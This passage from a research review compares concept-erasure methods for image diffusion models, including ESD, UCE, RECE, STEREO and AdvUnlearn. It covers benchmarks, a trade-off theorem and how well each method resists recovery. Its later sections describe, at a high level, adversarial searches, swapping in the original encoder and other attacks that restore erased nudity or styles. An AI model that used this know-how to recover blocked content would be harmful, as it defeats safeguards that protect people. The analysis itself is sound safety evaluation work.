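| Similar objects kept | 94.5 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 79.4 |

MACE erased best when the prompt contained the object's name, but UCE erased best when the prompt was a long description, and it also best preserved other objects. With art styles, however, UCE erased the target in 95.3% of images but kept similar styles in only 30.2%, compared with 58.1% for MACE and 68.7% for the unedited model.

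*EMMA* also reports that ESD amplifies gender and ethnic bias. Its main table supports this for gender, but ESD's ethnic bias scores in that table are no higher than the unedited model's in any domain.

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for rerunning such comparisons, with nine measures and twelve methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE. All the methods except SLD use Stable Diffusion 1.4. The library records the full settings of every experiment. Scores go on a public leaderboard for nudity erasure, and the paper itself contains none.

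### Is there a limit to clean erasure?

In every benchmark so far, the methods that erase well tend to damage other concepts. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can avoid this when concepts overlap inside the model. They ran thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" one at a time. Erasure is again the percentage of images that a classifier doesn't recognise as the target. Preservation is the classifier's accuracy on closely related concepts, such as "donkey" for "horse", as a percentage of its accuracy before the edit.

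| Method | Erasure | Preservation of related concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |

TRUST fine-tunes only the neurons that it associates with the target, and STEREO trains the model to resist attempts to bring the concept back. None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on preservation. UCE preserved related concepts best, but its erasure varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points. On prompts that only hint at the target, such as a jockey at a racetrack, the target appeared in 58.7% of images before editing, 10.5% after UCE and 20.9% after ESD (an average of the per-concept results).

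To measure overlap, Wang and colleagues record the numbers the network computes (its activations) at one cross-attention layer halfway through generation. The activations from all prompts that produce a horse form the "horse" region. They widen every region by a small radius and define the overlap κ as the share of the horse region's volume that also belongs to other concepts. They estimate κ by counting how many horse samples lie close to a sample from a related concept. The estimate was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

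Their theorem says that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

where ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target, and γ is how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts on average. L limits how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change as activations move. The proof has two main steps. If prompts that always drew a horse now do so with probability at most ε, their activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Prompts for other concepts that lie in the overlap must then move just as far, and the proof takes these to be at least a share κ of all prompts for other concepts.

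For example, Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174. With ε = 0.05, horse activations must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. Multiplying by κ shows that activations for other concepts must move by an average of at least about 4.4 when erasing "horse" and 1.5 when erasing "castle".

The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that a single L holds for both the original and the edited model, though the experiments estimate it only on the original. It also assumes that the edit moves everything in the overlap by at least some fixed amount. But an edit that responds to the word "horse" could move the activations for a horse prompt without moving those for a donkey prompt, even if the two were close together before the edit.

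The assumption about the share κ, which appears only in the appendix, is the hardest to accept. If a model knows 1,000 other concepts and only seven of them lie near "horse", prompts for those seven make up 0.7% of the total, so the overlap can't contain 81% of all prompts. The assumption is plausible only if "other concepts" means concepts close to the target.

Even if the bound holds, it limits the movement of activations, which doesn't always damage images. Of the five targets, ESD moved the activations of related concepts most when erasing "dog", yet it also preserved those concepts best, at 93.5%. When it erased "bear", the movement was slightly smaller, but preservation was only 58.0%.

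The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. STEREO's preservation fell steadily as overlap increased, from 32.0% for castle to 1.8% for dog. In tests of five more targets with four methods, average preservation also fell as overlap increased, though only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Some individual results exceeded 90 on erasure and 80 on preservation, including ESD on "snake", with 97.9 and 81.3, and two other methods on "castle". These were the two targets with the least overlap. However, the overlap estimates depend on the generation step, and castle's is 0.27 halfway through but 0.77 at step 10 of 50. The theorem therefore doesn't set the limit of 90 and 80, which is a pattern in these averages.

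### Why does UCE retain worst in one benchmark and best in another?

After erasing an object, UCE kept 39.35% of the other objects in UnlearnCanvas, the worst result of nine methods. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it kept 88.6% of related concepts, the best result of thirteen methods. The papers describe several differences in how ESD and UCE were run.

| Setting | UnlearnCanvas | Moon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
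|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on the benchmark's pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Form of ESD | ESD-x | not named | cross-attention layers only, 200 steps, η = 5 |
| UCE's substitute | the next style or object in alphabetical order | as in the original code | empty prompt |
| UCE's preserve list | none mentioned | as in the original code | none |

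A missing preserve list can't by itself explain UCE's poor result, because UCE did best in the thirteen-method comparison without one. The scoring can't explain it either. Wang and colleagues divide by the unedited model's accuracy, which raises the score, but UCE has the highest retention of the thirteen methods even without that adjustment, at 67.1% compared with 70.45% for the unedited model. They also test close relatives of the target, which should be harder to keep than the mixed objects in UnlearnCanvas.

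Part of the gap in retention probably comes from UCE's stronger erasure in UnlearnCanvas, where it erased 94.31% of object images, compared with 80.6% in the other test. The same trade-off appears with art styles, where UCE erased strongly and kept little in *EMMA* but erased weakly and kept much in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. But the 14-point difference in erasure seems too small to explain the 49-point difference in retention.

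The substitute is a more likely cause, though this is conjecture. UnlearnCanvas used UCE to replace each object with the next one alphabetically, such as cats with dogs, and wrote the substitute as a whole phrase, "An image of" followed by the object. If the erased concept was also a whole phrase, the edit may have changed the outputs for "an image of", which occurs in every test prompt. That would damage the images from every prompt, which is consistent with UCE's FID of 182.01 and poor cross-domain retention.

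The fine-tuned base model may also have made UCE's edit more harmful, but that can't be the whole explanation, since SalUn kept nearly everything on the same model.

The running times also suggest that the code or settings differed. UnlearnCanvas and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark both used A6000 graphics cards, and ESD took about the same time in each, 103 and 106 minutes. But UCE took about seven minutes in UnlearnCanvas and 0.1 minutes in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. Either the teams timed different parts of the process, or they ran UCE differently. *EMMA* reports that generating an image of an object takes 2.5 seconds with the unedited model and 14.7 seconds after UCE, which is also odd because UCE only changes the values in existing matrices and adds no computation.

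None of these papers tests which cause matters most. A simple experiment would be to run UCE on the ordinary and fine-tuned models, each once with an empty prompt as the substitute and once with the next object in the alphabet.

ESD's results also vary. It kept 55.78% of other objects in UnlearnCanvas, while it scored 80.6% on related concepts in the thirteen-method comparison. Both tests trained only the cross-attention layers, but the second used 200 training steps instead of the ESD paper's 1,000. Shorter training might explain both ESD's weaker erasure and its better retention in that comparison.

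Papers can report different results even on identical prompts. The ESD paper reports that ESD-u reduces nudity detections by 83%, while the UCE paper reports a 64% reduction for ESD-u. The counts in the MACE paper also work out to an 83% reduction for ESD-u, but to 76% for UCE, compared with 49% in the UCE paper. Different model settings or ways of counting could explain these differences.

### What a fair baseline run must report

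A paper that uses ESD or UCE as a baseline needs to give the exact base model (including any fine-tuning), the code version and the exact text used for the erased concept. For ESD, it also needs to give the layers trained, the number of training steps, the learning rate and η. For UCE, it also needs to give the substitute, the full preserve list and the strength of the term that penalises changes to the old weights.

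The paper should also report how much tuning each method received. If its own method is tuned for each target, the baselines should get the same tuning, or all methods should be compared at their published settings. Stronger erasure usually reduces retention, so the fairest comparison runs each method at several strengths and compares retention at equal levels of erasure. Scores for each concept, alongside the unedited model's scores on the same prompts, would reveal any target that a method barely erased despite a good average.

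## Can weight editing be relied on for copyright and safety?

Gandikota and colleagues intended ESD to let a developer release a model's weights without users being able to undo the erasure. They write in the ESD paper's abstract that the erasure "cannot be circumvented", but in the introduction they say only that users cannot easily circumvent it. The paper's main experiments can't show which claim is right, because they use ordinary prompts without trying to recover the erased concept.

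Weight editing is also a safeguard only if the unedited weights stay private. Most of this research tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but anyone can download the original model, so releasing an edited copy doesn't stop people from generating the erased concepts. The results are relevant to models that developers edit before the first release.

### Styles, works and training images

Legal concerns partly motivated ESD. Users had found that they could imitate an artist's style just by putting the artist's name in the prompt. In January 2023, Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, and no court had ruled when the ESD paper came out.

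Erasing a style stops the model from drawing in that style on request. Machine unlearning, the field that SalUn comes from, aims to remove the influence of particular images. The ESD paper distinguishes the two because unlearning assumes that the unwanted knowledge comes from a known set of images, whereas a style may come from a large and unknown part of the training data. ESD never identifies those images, and the edited weights are still a product of training on them.

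Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles. An artist's complaint against a developer is therefore mainly about whether the developer copied works to train the model and whether the model's output reproduces them. Erasing a style does nothing about the copying, and it may not prevent reproduction either. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from a model, it still generated *The Starry Night* from the painting's title. They also tested editing as a way to stop a model from producing near-copies of training images, and it almost eliminated them. That test is much closer to what a court would ask about. Van Gogh is the usual test case for erasing styles, but his paintings are out of copyright.

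### Characters, logos, newer models and text

Characters and logos match what the law protects more closely, because copyright can protect a character and trademark law protects logos. Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Unmasking the Veil*, repeated the experiments from *Ablating Concepts* and found that the standard edit left some well-known logos visible. They removed the Starbucks logo by training all of the image network's weights, with "logo" as the anchor concept. The score for logos in general also fell, and they suspect that the model had started to lose logos as a class, which might not suit users other than Starbucks.

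*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) erased protected characters from FLUX, a larger and more recent model, but a detector still found them in 10% of cases. The paper also remarks that FLUX seems to have lost many art styles already. Training on fewer artists' works, or on captions without their names, would have the same effect as editing the weights, so the missing styles aren't evidence that FLUX's developer edited them.

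*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* ran UCE on FLUX and three other recent models. On the I2P prompts, nudity detections on FLUX fell from 605 to 173, but FID rose from 21.3 to 30.7. For styles, the paper gives UCE an erasure score of 67.4% on FLUX, meaning that a classifier recognised the erased style in 32.6% of images. But the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of images from the unedited model, so if the two figures come from comparable prompts, UCE did not reduce recognition of the styles. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE reduced recognition from 62.1% to 38.2%.

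The idea behind ESD has also spread to language models. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to write about a dangerous subject as a novice would. Where ESD divides by the probability that an image shows the concept, ELM multiplies the probability of each text by

(P(text | novice) / P(text | expert))^η

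and trains small adapters to match the result. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B fell from 64.4% to 29.7%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%.

All these papers document the use of weight editing by researchers, who edit openly available models and measure the results. Evidence that developers, courts or regulators rely on it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a model's release notes or the terms of a settlement.

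### Does the model forget the concept or avoid it?

An edited model that draws a field when asked for a church may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first possibility destruction and the second avoidance. Gandikota co-wrote the paper, and this Lu is not the Lu of the MACE paper. If a model only avoids a concept, some other input should still make the model draw it.

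The researchers erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and tried several ways to recover each. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. RECE and STEREO are designed to resist recovery. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict badly on the target concept.

| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
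|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Optimised input search | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| A second kind of search | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Finishing an image begun by the unedited model | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all six methods appear to work. Under the optimised search, the concept reappears in about two thirds or more of the images from UCE and ESD-x, so the edited models could still draw it. This makes sense because both methods edit only the cross-attention layers. With ESD-u, which edits the other layers, the concept reappears about half as often.

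The test with partly generated images shows what the edited network still retains, but it is not a realistic threat, because anyone who can start an image with the unedited model can also finish it with that model. When a model edited with STEREO took over after 5 of the 50 steps, only 3.2% of the completed images were recognisable, compared with 21.2% when it took over after 10.

Erased concepts can sometimes reappear without an attack. In an appendix, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues changed only a routine generation setting, and the concept appeared in 13% of images for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x, compared with almost none at the default setting. They chose the best of several images in a related test and may have done so here, which would inflate the figures, but erasure that depends on a default setting is still fragile.

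Showing that a concept has been destroyed is harder than showing that the model avoids it, because a failed search doesn't prove that nothing is left. In individual cases, a test that used no search recovered a church from models on which both searches had failed. The two methods that best resisted the searches also did the most damage, even to concepts unrelated to the target, whereas the theorem discussed earlier concerned concepts that overlap with it.

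### What the robust methods add, and what they cost

RECE, RACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO all search for inputs that still produce the concept after an edit, and then erase those as well.

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECE, which builds on UCE. After the first closed-form edit, RECE computes which input now has the effect the erased name used to have, adds that input to the erase list and solves for the weights again. For nudity, it does this three times. An extra term limits how much each round changes the model, because without it images of unrelated things deteriorate badly. The process takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE and about an hour for ESD.

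On the I2P prompts, RECE reduced detections of nude body parts from 646 to 66, while ESD-u left 121 and UCE left 186. RECE lowered image quality only slightly. Its FID, measured here against the unedited model's images, was 2.82, compared with 1.82 for UCE and 3.73 for ESD-u.

RECE is less robust than its average suggests. Across three attacks, nudity came back in an average of 47.9% of cases with RECE, compared with 64.3% with UCE and 66.4% with ESD-u. But on the two attacks that use the model's weights, the rate was about 65% for both RECE and ESD-u. RECE's whole lead over ESD-u comes from the third attack, where the rates were 13.4% for RECE and 69.7% for ESD-u. In the tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, RECE also improved on UCE only modestly under the optimised search.

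Gong and colleagues also found that erasing "nudity" removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. RECE cut detections of female nudity from 204 to 8, but those of male nudity only from 56 to 10. UCE left more of both, with 37 female and 27 male detections. When they prompted the unedited model with only the word "nudity", nearly all the detections were female. Erasing the word therefore mostly removes what the model associates with it, and a developer would need to check separately for other nudity.

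*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) adds adversarial training to ESD. At every training step, it searches for a small change δ to the concept's embedding c that brings the concept back. It then trains the model's prediction for c + δ, instead of c, towards ESD's usual target. This erases the concept's name and a small neighbourhood around it in embedding space. The search covers only one denoising step at a time because a full search would make training far too slow.

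AdvUnlearn, introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), also trains against such inputs. Its developers found that this greatly reduced image quality, so they added a term that preserves the model's behavior on a chosen set of harmless prompts. They also edit the text encoder, which turns prompts into embeddings, instead of the image network, so one edited encoder can serve several image models. But if the weights are released, a user can undo the erasure by putting the original encoder back.

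*EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The nudity columns give the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity. The style column gives a similarity score under attack for the erased styles of Van Gogh and Caravaggio, where lower is better.

| Method | Nudity, I2P prompts | Nudity, under attack | Style similarity, under attack | FID | Training time |
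|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.7 | 100 | not given | 18.92 | none |
| UCE | 19.7 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 18.42 | 5 seconds |
| ESD | 13.3 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 18.84 | 45 minutes |
| RACE | 2.8 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 21.43 | 225 minutes |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4 | 16.9 | 47.3 | 21.64 | 24 hours |

RACE lowers the recovery of nudity by 28 percentage points relative to ESD, close to the 30% reduction that Kim and colleagues report, but makes almost no difference for art styles. AdvUnlearn helps with both nudity and art styles, but takes 32 times as long to train as ESD. RACE and AdvUnlearn also make everyday images noticeably worse. Adversarial training may not be the only way to get this protection. EraseFlow, which Kusumba and colleagues propose, does not use it and allowed nudity in 33.9% of cases after less than three minutes of training, with an FID of 17.93.

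AdvUnlearn did well on this test, but Kusumba and colleagues point out that it trains against the same attack the test uses. It did much worse against a different attack in *BARRIER* (2026), which reports recovery rates of 3.4%, 0% and 66.3% for AdvUnlearn across three attacks on models with nudity erased. The third attack searches a larger space of inputs than the other two. *SuMa* (2025) found that AdvUnlearn also had problems erasing Mickey Mouse when ordinary prompts named him.

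*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to address this weakness. The first stage alternates between erasing the concept and searching for inputs that restore it, and collects those inputs. The second stage discards the edited model, returns to the original and erases the concept once, steering away from all the collected inputs and towards an anchor concept. The first stage can therefore search as aggressively as needed, because the damage it does to the model doesn't carry over to the second.

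In the same three tests in *BARRIER*, STEREO allowed recovery in 4.2%, 2.1% and 4.2% of cases. It was also far more robust than ESD and UCE in the comparison by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues.

Researchers disagree about how much STEREO degrades a model's other outputs. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) compared fifteen methods and found that only STEREO and the paper's own method balanced robustness and image quality well. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) found that STEREO significantly harms other concepts, although it judged the trade-offs of ESD and UCE to be weaker than those of its own method too.

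The choice of measure probably explains much of this disagreement. STEREO seems to do little damage on everyday captions, with an FID of 15.70 in *BARRIER* compared with 14.13 for the unedited model. But in the tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, a classifier recognised only 52.8% of unrelated concepts after STEREO was applied, and STEREO preserved few related concepts in the thirteen-method comparison described earlier. FID is calculated over thousands of everyday scenes together, so it can stay low while particular objects disappear. The erased concepts also differed, which may account for part of the gap.

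STEREO has since proved vulnerable to a newer attack. In October 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported a setting in which STEREO reduced the success rate of every older attack to 0%, but the newer one still succeeded in 94% of cases. In another setting, the newer attack succeeded in 46% of cases against STEREO, compared with 60% to 74% against the other erasure baselines. Its success rate against their own method, VisualErase, was 0% in both settings. AdvUnlearn and STEREO also did very well against the attacks they were designed to resist, so a developer should wait for other groups to test VisualErase before trusting that result.

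### Hosted services and released weights

How much these failures matter depends on what users can access. As Kim and colleagues note, services such as Midjourney mostly accept only text prompts, so attacks that need the weights don't work on them directly. The third attack in the RECE paper doesn't need the weights, and its results vary widely. Gong and colleagues, who had to rebuild the attack, recovered nudity in 33.1% of cases after UCE and 69.7% after ESD-u. Kusumba and colleagues recovered it in 10.1% of cases after UCE and 13.9% after ESD, compared with 59.5% for the unedited model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* reports that UCE lowered the attack's success rate on FLUX only from 28.4% to 24.5%.

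Weight editing can be a useful extra safeguard for a hosted service, as long as the operator tests it on the model in use. The operator can also filter prompts and images, and users can't switch those filters off.

ESD was meant to protect models whose weights are released, where filters are easy to remove, but the evidence is against it in that setting. Users with the weights can run all the searches described above. They can also train the model further, which these tests don't measure because they leave the edited weights unchanged. A developer who must be sure that a released model can't produce something shouldn't rely on ESD or UCE. Leaving the material out of the training data is safer in principle, but Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced nudity after its developers tried to do this.
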